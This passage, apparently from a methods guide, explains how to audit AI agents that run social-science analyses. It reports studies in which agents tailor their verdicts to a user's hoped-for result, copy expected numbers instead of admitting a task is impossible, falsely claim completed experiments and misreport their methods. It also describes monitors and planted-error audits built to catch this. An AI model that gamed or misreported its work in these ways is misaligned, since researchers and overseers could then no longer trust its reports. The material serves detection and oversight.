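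Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between framings but did not close it. On the television question, even the approved estimates ranged from negative to positive. The approved analyses differed in how many background variables they controlled for, which type of regression they used, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled survey years. An experienced reviewer could accept any of these choices. The auditor judged each run on its own, and many runs with different answers were defensible. This kind of audit can't detect that a researcher ran thirty sound analyses and submitted the most convenient one.

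A tighter specification can help. Bertran and colleagues also gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them deviate from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion.

### How one instruction reversed the verdicts

When framing changes a verdict, the analysis may or may not have changed too. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of framing on each separately. They had Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI in which an LLM writes and runs code with little supervision, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 human teams had tested the same question on identical data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to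 strongly positive. Each run had to write a plan before analysing anything, carry it out, and choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable.

Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with an added instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
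|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a run's estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs with the verdict "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit rule for the verdict | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed little. When it was instructed to seek support, about three quarters of its estimates still did not significantly favour the hypothesis. An auditor who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

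Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to runs that left out the decision rule. A typical rule in the neutral runs was to declare support if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. Reporting support from mostly insignificant estimates would visibly break such a rule, but a run with no rule can describe the same estimates as leaning in the right direction and call that support. Of the 12 runs that planned no rule under the instruction, at least 10 concluded in favour of the hypothesis, compared with 2 of 9 such runs under the neutral prompt.

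However, missing rules in the plans explain only part of the change. The number of plans without a rule rose by just three, to 12, and those 12 runs would have produced about three verdicts of "support" at the rate seen under the neutral prompt. The totals also imply that at least six of the eight runs that did plan a rule concluded "support", compared with none of 11 under the neutral prompt. Runs that planned a rule seem to have dropped it by the end, because the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from ten to two. Planning a rule therefore offers little protection unless something forces the run to apply it in its conclusion.

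Only three runs openly loosened their criterion. One of them found that 16 of its 18 main effects pointed in the predicted direction, and only then adopted a rule based on counting such effects. The chance of 16 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin is less than one in a thousand. But the 18 effects came from the same surveys and countries, so they would tend to point the same way even by chance.

Some of the study's results are reassuring. Both agents' estimates were close to those of the human teams on most outcomes, and the agents did not all use the same method. When the prompt gave the agents a strong belief that immigration erodes support for social policy, but did not tell them to find that effect, their average estimates did not change. Human teams with anti-immigration views had produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams. With the belief prompt, the number of runs that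 judged the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 in Claude Code and from 3 to 4 in Codex. These increases are within chance variation, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in 20 runs. Codex also largely ignored the instruction to seek support for the hypothesis.

These results come from two agents and one question. The neutral prompt also told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have kept the rate of support under that prompt low. The link between estimates and verdicts was also loose among the human teams, where the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

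### Whether more capable models resist pressure

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether better models ignore hints about the desired answer, using artificial data with known price effects. The dataset had prices from 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. Prices rose by 7% to 10% after the merger in three departments and did not change in the other three. Fourteen LLMs analysed the data under three prompts: a neutral one, one from a user who wanted to show that prices rose, and one from a user who wanted to show that they didn't. The test was also run on a second version of the data, with the hospitals relabelled as shops, giving 2,160 responses in total.

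The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted no effect. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model knows more defensible ways to analyse the data and can better infer what the user hopes to see. The fourteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. Still, a high score on a capability benchmark is not evidence that a model resists pressure.

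In this study the estimates appeared to change, whereas Claude Code's estimates on immigration hardly did. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so a changed verdict also counted as a changed estimate. The tasks also differed, since the immigration study required a written plan and a full table of effects, while the hospital prompts asked only for an answer. A required plan may well keep the estimates stable even when it doesn't keep the verdict from changing.

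Asher, Malzahn and colleagues studied the same risk in a working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* Bertran and colleagues cite it as evidence that LLMs can tailor analytical conclusions to what they think the researcher wants.

### Rerunning an analysis without showing the answer

AI agents are much more reliable when they only have to repeat an analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 published papers. The agent receives the original data and code and has to obtain the published result. Claude Code succeeded on 93.4% of tasks and Codex on 62.1%. Many of Codex's failures came from missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. Except for ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, the benchmark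 includes only tasks whose code had given identical results in three manual runs, so these rates apply mainly to code that already works.

The ten impossible tasks matter most for an auditor. Without the published paper, both agents recognised all ten as impossible in every run. When they also received the paper, Claude Code recognised them 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but withholding the report takes no extra work, so an auditor who has an agent rerun an analysis should do that and compare the numbers afterwards.

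An auditor also needs the code. In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the original paper. Given only the paper's methods text, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% of them and Codex for 78%. But each agent exactly matched only about 1% or fewer of the published figures. Given the original code, both matched every figure. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new analysis code for 48 papers that people had already confirmed as reproducible. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and more than 70% fell within the 95% intervals. Rewriting an analysis from its description is therefore a reasonable check on the direction of a result but a weak check on the exact figures.

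### Copies of one model are not independent people

An analysis can follow its plan, reproduce exactly and still have a meaningless p-value. A standard significance test assumes that every observation adds new information. A simulation can violate this assumption by collecting a hundred responses from the same LLM to the same prompt, whereas each new respondent in a survey is a different person.

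Suppose a researcher writes 20 profiles and randomly assigns ten to read a persuasive message and ten to read nothing. The profiles' average answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, and repeated answers from one profile have a standard deviation of 0.3. The group with the message scores 0.3 points higher. The table shows approximate p-values when the researcher asks each profile once or a hundred times, assuming the difference stays at 0.3. It compares an analysis that counts every response as a person with one that first averages the responses from each profile.

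| Responses per profile | "Participants" per group | p-value, counting responses | p-value, counting profiles | False positives when counting responses, if the message has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 100 | 1,000 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | 84% |

Nothing about the message changes from row to row. The extra responses measure each profile's average more precisely, but they don't show how a new profile would answer. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that *m* responses from one profile are worth:

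*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the share of all variation that comes from differences between profiles, which is 1² ÷ (1² + 0.3²) = 0.917. A hundred responses are therefore worth 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.917) = 1.09 independent answers. A better design would show both versions to all 20 profiles in separate sessions and analyse one difference per profile, so that differences between profiles cancel.

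Writing 1,000 different profiles solves this problem, but a single LLM still produces all the answers, and adding simulated participants cannot remove an error they share. An error that raises both groups' answers equally cancels out of the comparison, but an exaggerated response to the message doesn't. Using three LLMs gives at most three observations of how LLMs react, and probably fewer in effect, since different models share many errors.

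When participants interact, each run counts as one observation, as the plan for the feed study specifies. But with 100 users and 30 rounds, each run produces 3,000 rows of data, and 30 runs produce 90,000 rows for each feed. An analysis agent that receives this table without an explanation could easily treat every row as an observation, so the auditor should check the sample size in the code that computes the test. Bertran and colleagues' auditor scored how analyses handled clusters and reported the unit of analysis, so its criteria would suit simulations too if its instructions define that unit.

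The auditor can also test the whole analysis by giving both groups the same condition, so that there is no true effect to find. Each trial uses newly drawn profiles or new runs, and the analysis program computes a p-value. In a hundred trials, about five should be significant at the 0.05 level. If fifty are, the program is counting copies of the same simulated respondent as separate people.

### Checks on the analysis and the verdict

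The most useful safeguard is to have a program decide the verdict instead of the LLM. A few lines of code can read the estimates and intervals, apply the registered rule and return "supported", "not supported" or "undecided". The report must use that word, and any argument for a different reading can appear next to it. Bertran and colleagues found a small example of why this is better than relying on an AI auditor. In under 1% of runs, the analyst declared support for an effect in the wrong direction, or the reverse, and the auditor did not consistently notice. A program that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction corrected these cases.

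The auditor should also read the exact prompt that the analysis agent received, because an automated system can itself push the agent towards supporting the hypothesis. YuLan-OneSim's analysis agent reads the ODD protocol, which may already state the expected result as a fact. S-Researcher's review agent keeps commenting until it rates the findings as well supported, which might favour a firm verdict over "undecided". A neutral prompt asks for the size of the difference between two groups, and it can label them A and B so that the analyst doesn't know which result would support the hypothesis. Allen and Peterson recommend repeating an analysis under neutral, confirming and disconfirming framings. If the answer changes, something other than the data is affecting it.

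Repeating the analysis under the neutral prompt shows how much the verdict depends on the analyst's choices. The auditor gives the same data and estimand to several fresh sessions, preferably with more than one LLM. Three sessions are too few, because if one session in five would reach a different verdict, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three give the majority verdict and the disagreement goes unseen. With ten sessions, that chance falls to 11% (0.8¹⁰). Varying the simulation's settings is a separate test that requires new data.

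The report should include every estimate from these sessions, along with any that the original system computed and dropped. Bertran and colleagues recommend a specification curve for any AI-generated analysis, with the prompts disclosed alongside the code and data. Counting the estimates can mislead because some sessions produce far more than others. In the immigration study, each Claude Code run produced between 14 and 107 estimates, and the largest group of models with identical specifications contained 18. Alizadeh and colleagues weighted each run equally in their summary, which prevents a run with many estimates from dominating, but duplicates within a run still need to be removed or marked.

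A full set of estimates doesn't determine the conclusion by itself. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) warns that the question of what to conclude from such a set is more pressing now that AI makes analyses easy to run, and that nuance could be lost. For a preregistered study, the registered analysis should determine the verdict, and the other estimates show how much that verdict depends on the choice of analysis. If the registered analysis of the feed study gives "supported" and six of ten other defensible analyses give "undecided", the report should state both results in the same sentence.

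## Checking the report against the run record

Even when a program determines the verdict, an LLM still describes the method, chooses which numbers to mention and explains what they mean. It can misstate the run in any of these places even if the analysis was sound, and the error won't show in fluent prose. The auditor therefore has to compare the report with the run record.

### How a well-written report goes wrong

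The table shows five kinds of misstatement, using invented sentences from a report on the feed study.

| Misstatement | Sentence in the report | What the run record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misplaced number | "Across three models, popularity ranking moved the camps 0.31 points further apart." | One model gave 0.31; the average is 0.18 |
| Omitted failure | "We ran 90 simulations for each feed." | Twelve popularity runs stopped early, and the analysis dropped them |
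| Undisclosed substitution | "We used the three registered models." | One model was unavailable, so the system used a smaller one |
| Unsupported causal language | "Users became more extreme because they posted often." | The program assigned the feeds but not how often anyone posted |
| Claim about people | "Social media users drift apart when platforms rank by popularity." | Every user was an LLM |

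Misplaced numbers seem to be more common than invented ones. In the benchmark described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), AI research agents typically did the work and recorded real results, then attached some of those results to the wrong thing in their write-ups. Searching the output files for a reported number usually misses this error. That check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims in the benchmark's samples, and 88% of decoy values made to be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* recommends storing each result under an explicit label and generating the report from those files, so that nobody retypes a number.

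A report can also describe its method wrongly even when all its numbers are right. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories produced by AI research agents and found at least one mismatch between claims and code in 28 of them. In eight of those, the reported results could be reproduced exactly, so an auditor who only reran the code would have passed them.

Agents can also falsely report success. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a test in which an agent claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists a subtler failure, in which an agent notices contrary evidence during the analysis and then ignores it in the conclusions. To find such cases, an auditor can search the analysis agent's notes for anomalies and check whether the report mentions each one.

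Causal language needs a separate check because some of it is justified. The program decides which feed each simulated society gets, so "popularity ranking increased the distance" is a fair causal statement about the simulation. The design doesn't support the causal claim about frequent posting, because users who post often may differ in other ways.

Two accurate descriptions of one number can also leave different impressions. In a game from one of S-Researcher's case studies, a leader contributes to a shared fund, either voluntarily or because the rules require it. Wang and colleagues call the effect of this difference on simulated followers "statistically significant" in their results and "near-zero" in their discussion. The estimate is 0.104, compared with 0.794 for the amount the leader gives, so both descriptions are defensible, but someone who read only one of the two sections would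 get the wrong idea.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which the agents began with marketable claims but, to the researchers' surprise, gave them up in favour of negative results. One agent also supplied a single script that reproduced every result. Two cases can't show how often agents behave this well, but they show that an auditor shouldn't assume misreporting.

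### Tracing one sentence

The first sentence in the table is "Across three models, popularity ranking moved the camps 0.31 points further apart." The auditor traces it back through the record in four steps.

1. **The results table.** The three models' estimates are 0.31, 0.14 and 0.09, which average 0.18. The sentence is already wrong, but the auditor continues because 0.18 may be wrong too.
2. **The code.** The auditor finds the lines that produce 0.18 and reruns them. The calculation is correct, but it includes only 78 of the 90 popularity runs, because it skips any run that didn't finish.
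3. **The raw responses.** The auditor picks a few runs at random and recomputes the distance between the camps from the saved answers. The distances match. But the replies labelled as the third model's carry the name of a smaller model.
4. **The prompt.** The full text sent to the LLM contains a profile that another LLM made up, so "the camps" are groups of invented people.

An accurate sentence would be: "In simulations with two of the three registered models and one substitute, the camps ended 0.18 points further apart under popularity ranking, counting the 78 of 90 popularity runs that finished." An LLM revising for clarity would not write this, perhaps because it is longer and much less impressive.

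Tracing the report's sentences back to the run record finds false statements but not omissions, because an omitted failure has no sentence to trace. To find omissions, the auditor lists every run, retry and estimate in the record and looks for each in the report. Some statements should raise suspicion immediately, such as a quotation from a participant in a report by YuLan-OneSim's analysis agent. The agent's documented inputs don't include participants' answers, so the quotation would need a source.

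Programs can do some of this checking. An audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compared a generated report's code names, parameter values, metrics, citations and figures with the underlying files. It found no substantive mismatch, but the paper warns that these checks don't replace an audit of each claim. Two measures from *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) help explain why. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source, and provenance soundness is whether the source supports the claim. Linking the 0.31 sentence to the results table would improve coverage, but the sentence would still be false.

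### How people and LLMs have rated the reports

In the 2025 YuLan-OneSim paper, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate eight reports by the AI Social Researcher, one from each field. The average overall rating was 3.31 out of 5. Structure scored highest at 4.00, followed by content at 3.63, insight at 3.25 and practical utility at 3.00.

The toolkit's own reviewer agent scores almost exactly these qualities when it asks for revisions, so the evaluation largely repeated a test that the system had already been revising for. The content score was meant to include correctness, but the paper doesn't describe giving GPT-4o the simulation data. Without that data, GPT-4o could judge only whether the report sounded correct.

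Three human experts in the social sciences and humanities read the full report of each of S-Researcher's three case studies and scored it on twelve points. The averages were 3.89 for a study of how culture spreads, 3.82 for the game with a leader and 3.47 for a study of which pupils get a teacher's attention. Wang and colleagues attribute the lowest score mainly to weaker analysis and writing, which they trace to the small differences between the rival hypotheses. This weakness is worrying because careful wording matters most when differences are small.

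The experts praised the logical flow and the soundness of the conclusions. Their most frequent criticisms were too little engagement with existing research, superficial discussion of theory and missing robustness checks. Without those checks, the experts' praise doesn't show that the conclusions are robust.

A reviewer agent that rewards structure and insight can also miss false numbers. If someone changed 0.18 to 0.31 throughout a copy of the feed report, the structure would stay the same and the discussion might seem more insightful, because a larger effect is easier to interpret. An auditor can test any reviewer agent by altering a report's numbers in this way and having the agent score both versions. If the altered version scores at least as high as the original, the agent's score is not evidence that a report's numbers are correct.

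The revision loop may make a report less accurate. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites studies in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by LLMs and marked down critical statements and warnings about risks. A system that rewrites each section until such a reviewer approves it may therefore remove its caveats.

### ABE-Ralph: checking that the experiment took place

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, which was built to check whether an AI agent ran the experiment it was meant to run. The agent's task is to reproduce a published paper. Before it writes any code, ABE-Ralph uses a contract, a structured file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods, essential components, measures and expected values.

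Three checks follow the run. The first compares the run's numbers with the paper's, the second has an LLM judge whether the agent's report supports the paper's claims, and the third searches the code for the essential components. The first check has its own gap between description and code. According to the main text, the result must have the right direction and fall within a tolerance, but the procedure printed in the appendix checks only that the expected entries exist.

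Yu and colleagues tested ABE-Ralph on 30 reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning, all outside social science. Thirteen runs were clean and 17 had at least one of the failures below. The last column gives invented examples of equivalent failures in the feed study.

| Failure | Runs | Example from the test | Equivalent in the feed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations | Only one of the three models runs |
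| Silent change of protocol | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch | The simulation stops after 10 rounds instead of 30 |
| Core method missing or replaced | 5 | The method needed for comparison never ran | A fixed rule answers for some users |
| Small scale reverses the conclusion | 4 | A simpler model won because there was too little data | Ten users are too few for camps to form |
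| Results under the wrong label | 2 | The file said "acc" instead of "accuracy" | The analysis can't find the file for one feed |

In the most blatant case, none of the nine runs in the required environments finished, but the report claimed success based on a different, simpler task. ABE-Ralph did well by the usual standard of whether the program runs, with a "robust execution rate" of 93%, but more than half of the experiments were incomplete.

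The 17 failures are only those that ABE-Ralph detected. Yu and colleagues don't report how many it missed or how many of its alarms were false. ABE-Ralph also uses Claude both to carry out the experiment and to make the second check. Searching the code for a component may not reveal whether the program ever uses it.

A new simulated study has no published result to use as a reference, but its preregistered plan can take the place of the contract. A program can then compare the planned models, rounds, participants and runs with those in the record. In the feed study, this would catch the substitute model and the 12 missing runs without needing an LLM to judge anything.

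### DiscoveryAgent: what access to the records adds

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the records. The paper's research system saves a checkpoint after every query to one of its agents and keeps its code under version control. Separate audit agents can search this record and answer a scientist's questions about it. The standard versions of these audit agents can read files but not change them.

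The first test used a study that classified variable stars. The team took 50 claims from the final report and corrupted 25 of them. Some corruptions altered a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat, overstated an effect or described a validation that never happened. The team repeated this with five different selections of 25 claims. An auditor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then judged every claim. The team reported its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of corrupted claims it found with the share of flagged claims that were in fact corrupted. A perfect auditor scores 1.

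The auditor scored 0.965 with the records, which is about what it would get by finding 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and raising one false alarm. It scored 0.268 with only the report, as if it had found about four and raised no false alarms. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without records must have missed most of the corrupted claims. This is a good reason to doubt any review, by a person or an LLM, that relies on the report alone.

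The records also have to be well organised. The same auditor did worse on the records of two other research systems. In one, the corruption raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the true value was in another file that the summary pointed to. In the other, the corruption deleted a warning that the researchers had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

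In the second test, eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review an AI-generated paper on protein variants that contained 36 planted errors.

| | Paper and code only | Also the records and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

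The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The comparison group also couldn't use AI tools, so the test can't separate the benefit of the records from that of an AI assistant. Even the better-equipped reviewers found only about 10% of the planted errors in their hour. The team had removed the easiest errors beforehand, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to find. Some of the unmatched problems may also have been real errors in the paper.

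Both tests are outside social science, but an economist also used DiscoveryAgent to study the cost of home insurance in Florida. The economist wanted a description of who pays how much, but the system kept making causal claims that needed correcting between rounds. Comparing the report with the record might not reveal this error, because the same causal language could appear in both, so the auditor has to check whether the study's design supports the causal claims.

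### AutoAnalysis: an auditor from another developer

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses one company's model to check the work of another company's models. The system is closer to social science, but instead of running simulations it combines published experiments on how well people perform with help from AI. OpenAI's GPT models select the papers and extract the numbers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then re-examines a random sample of 30 papers at each stage.

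| Stage | Work done by the GPT models | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | Kept 2,403 of 15,495 | 90% agreement |
| Reading full papers | Kept 420 of 2,403 | 83% agreement |
| Extracting data | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers | No wrong average, standard deviation or sample size found |

The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because the pipeline rejects most papers. If the samples resembled the full set, an auditor that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with the pipeline 84% of the time at the first stage and 83% at the second. At the second stage, the auditor disagreed only when it couldn't get the full text. A more informative audit would sample equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers and report the agreement rate for each group.

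The result for data extraction is stronger, but 30 papers is a small sample. If 10% of the papers contained errors, a random sample of 30 would include none of those papers about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The audit therefore makes an error rate above 10% unlikely, provided Claude would have recognised the errors. A rate of 10% would still mean 42 papers with errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues are cautious about these audits. They point out that agreement between two models does not establish accuracy, and they describe their own checks of 30 papers per stage as a sanity check.

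### Shared blind spots and limited attention

A second auditor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two auditors each miss 25% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, about 6% of errors get past both (0.25 × 0.25). If they miss the same errors, 25% still get past.

LLMs from different developers probably fall somewhere in between, since the sixteen models in Bang and colleagues' study shared most of their errors. Using another developer's model is still better than having a model check its own work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly did in Bertran and colleagues' study. Checks that leave little to judgement, such as recomputing an average or counting the finished runs, are the most independent, and it hardly matters which model wrote the program for them.

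The auditor also depends on a record that the audited system may have written. A separate program should therefore save the prompts and responses as they pass between the simulation and the LLM, and store them where the research agent can't edit them.

Checking also has to take little enough effort that people will do it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* defines a research agent as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. The paper describes how reviewers of an earlier system, The AI Scientist, spent hours going through code and logs to work out what one of its experiments had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research themselves.

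When time is short, a person can check the headline claims and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a report makes 60 other claims, six of them false, and the person traces 20. The chance of missing all six is about 8%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out that a report is unreliable, although it will miss most of the false claims. The sample should include claims that an audit agent has approved as well as those it has flagged, because otherwise nobody checks the agent.

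### Estimating what an audit missed

The auditor's manager can estimate how many errors an audit misses by planting known errors in a copy of the report and counting how many of them the auditor finds.

Suppose the manager plants 36 errors and the auditor finds 27 of them, along with six genuine errors that nobody had planted. The detection rate is 27 ÷ 36 = 75%. If the auditor finds genuine errors at the same rate, the report originally contained about

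6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 genuine errors,

so the auditor missed about two. With only 36 planted errors, the detection rate is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 59% to 86%. At the lower end, six errors found would suggest about four missed, and at the upper end about one. Chance also affects the six. Even if the detection rate were exactly 75%, an auditor would find six or fewer errors in a report with 12 about 5% of the time.

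The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as genuine ones. If the auditor finds only 40% of genuine errors, the report contained about 15 and the auditor missed about nine. Genuine errors could easily be harder to find, because a planted error contradicts an otherwise consistent report, while a system that misinterpreted its own experiment may repeat the same mistake in the text, the tables and the code.

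Planting different kinds of error and calculating a rate for each makes the assumption more reasonable. The next table divides the same 36 planted and six genuine errors into two kinds.

| Kind of error | Planted | Found | Detection rate | Genuine errors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 18 | 17 | 94% | 1 | 1 |
| Overstated or causal wording | 18 | 10 | 56% | 5 | 9 |
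| Both | 36 | 27 | 75% | 6 | 10 |

The estimate of missed errors rises from two to four because most of the real errors are of the kind this auditor often misses. The rates for each kind are even less certain than the overall rate, since each is based on only 18 planted errors.

The eight corruption types in Queen and colleagues' first test are a good starting list of errors to plant. For a simulated study, the manager could add a substituted model, an unreported failed run and a sentence that describes simulated participants as people. Someone also has to confirm that each unplanted error the auditor finds is real, because false alarms would inflate the estimate. The auditor should not see the list of planted errors until the audit is over. The manager should make corrections in the original report, so that no planted error reaches the published version.

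## A worked audit of three published studies

Wang and colleagues demonstrate S-Researcher with three case studies, one for each of its modes of reasoning. The three studies are checked in very different ways.

| Study | Question | Simulation | Reported finding | Reported check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | How do contacts between similar neighbours shape a society's culture? | 100 participants, 100 rounds, three runs | Neighbours grow alike, but the society stays diverse | Agreement with a theory |
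| Teachers | Which pupils get a teacher's attention? | 5,525 pupils in 221 classes, 30 rounds, three runs per hypothesis | Pupils who express themselves well | A survey of Chinese schools |
| Public goods | How do a leader's contribution and the intention behind it affect followers? | 100 followers in each of six conditions, three runs | Followers mostly go by the amount, and give more if the leader had no choice | An experiment with 120 people |

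The paper links to the online simulator but gives no data, code or prompts for these studies, and it doesn't name the LLM that played the participants. An auditor therefore cannot trace a result back to a run record, but can still test the printed figures against each other and against other published work. Those checks are enough to change several of the conclusions.

### Culture: what the figures measure

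The first study takes its theory from Axelrod (1997), who asked in *The Dissemination of Culture* why differences survive if people become more alike whenever they interact. In his model, each site on a grid has a culture, which is a list of features such as language or dress, each with one of several possible values. The program repeatedly picks a site and one of its neighbours. The chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they agree, so neighbours with nothing in common never interact. If they do interact, the site copies one of the neighbour's values. Depending on the settings, one culture takes over or several survive.

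S-Researcher placed 100 simulated participants on a ten-by-ten grid. Each participant had five features (music, diet, fashion, politics and leisure), and each feature had five possible values. Wang and colleagues report that neighbours converged while about 65 distinct cultures remained, and they take this as a rediscovery of Axelrod's result without any theory to guide the participants. But half of Axelrod's mechanism was in place before the first LLM call, because the question given to the system included the premise that people interact more with culturally similar neighbours, and the protocol made such neighbours more likely to interact.

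The main figure for "local convergence" is an average similarity that rises from about 0.20 to about 0.24. This cannot be the average for neighbours. By round 100, half of all neighbouring pairs had a similarity of at least 0.6, so even if the other half had nothing in common, the average would be

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30.

The figure does fit an average over all 4,950 pairs of participants, of whom only 180 pairs are neighbours on a grid with edges. For any one feature, the chance that two randomly chosen participants agree is the sum of the squared shares of its values. The most common value of each feature ended with a share of 32% to 37%. Taking 35%, and splitting the rest evenly among the other four values, gives

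0.35² + 4 × 0.1625² = 0.228,

and a slightly uneven split gives 0.24. So the number labelled local convergence almost certainly describes the whole society. The share of similar neighbours is better evidence that neighbours grew alike, although it has a problem of its own, as the next table shows.

| Printed figure | Recalculation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity rose by 21.0%, from about 0.20 to about 0.24 | 0.20 × 1.21 = 0.242 | Correct, but mislabelled |
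| 12% of neighbouring pairs had a similarity of 0.6 or more in round 1, and 50% in round 100 | Random profiles would give 5.8% | Unclear; the first count may come after a round of interaction |
| The most common value's share rose from 20% to between 32% and 37% | Among 100 random profiles, the most common of five values averages about 25% | Rise probably overstated |
| About 65 cultures remained, with 38% in clusters of four or more | 38% of 65 clusters would need about 100 participants for the large clusters alone | Possible only if 38% is a share of participants |

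The last row also shows that little merging had happened. If 38 participants belonged to clusters of at least four, there were at most nine such clusters. The other 62 participants then had at least 56 cultures among them, so at least 50 participants had a culture that nobody else in their area shared. This assumes that both figures define a cluster the same way.

A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had run nominally the same design on YuLan-OneSim, with the same grid, features and number of values. Their measure of local convergence, the average similarity of neighbours, had passed 0.50 by round 60 and was still rising. The number of cultural regions, meaning connected groups with identical cultures, levelled off at 35 to 40, compared with 65 in the 2026 study. The neighbour average in the 2026 study could be anything from 0.30 to 0.70, so it may agree with the earlier run, but the number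 of regions clearly doesn't. A different LLM or prompt could explain the gap, which the 2026 paper doesn't discuss.

The 2025 paper divides the number of regions by the number of participants and calls the result "global polarization". With random profiles, almost everyone starts as a separate region, so the measure begins near its maximum of 1. Any run that ends before everyone agrees will then seem to combine convergence with polarisation, even if participants copy their neighbours at random. According to a figure caption, the measure rises at first, which is hardly possible when it starts near 1. The text correctly describes a fall.

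### Culture: what Axelrod's model predicts

Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation* includes his published table of the number of regions left at the end for several settings. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) checked the results in *Aligning Simulation Models* by building the same rule into a separate program. The figures below are averages of ten runs on a ten-by-ten grid with five features. The second column gives the calculated probability that two random neighbours match on no feature, which is 0.8⁵, or 33%, when there are five possible values per feature.

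| Values per feature | Neighbours with nothing in common at the start | Regions at the end, Axelrod's program | Regions at the end, second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 59% | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 71% | 20.0 | 21.3 |

The first row shows S-Researcher's settings. All twenty runs with these settings ended with a single culture, because most neighbours can interact from the start and the others soon come to have something in common. Axelrod's model therefore predicts that diversity disappears under these settings. A society that settled permanently into 65 cultures would contradict the model, yet the paper presents this outcome as confirmation. The experts who rated S-Researcher's reports gave this study the highest average rating of the three.

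More likely, the simulation stopped too early. Axelrod counts time in events, each of which activates one site. If every participant acted once a round, S-Researcher's 100 rounds amount to 10,000 events. Axelrod's sample run, which had ten values per feature, still had many regions after 20,000 events, the largest with four or five sites. It settled into three regions after about 81,000 events. The comparison is rough because an LLM may copy its neighbours more or less readily than Axelrod's rule does.

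A run of Axelrod's model is over only when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, as *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* explains. *Bridging Computational Social Science and Deep Learning* (2025) formally defines local convergence in the same way, requiring the similarity of neighbours to approach 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues report how many pairs had reached 0.6 but not how many had reached 0 or 1, so a reader cannot tell how close the run was to finishing.

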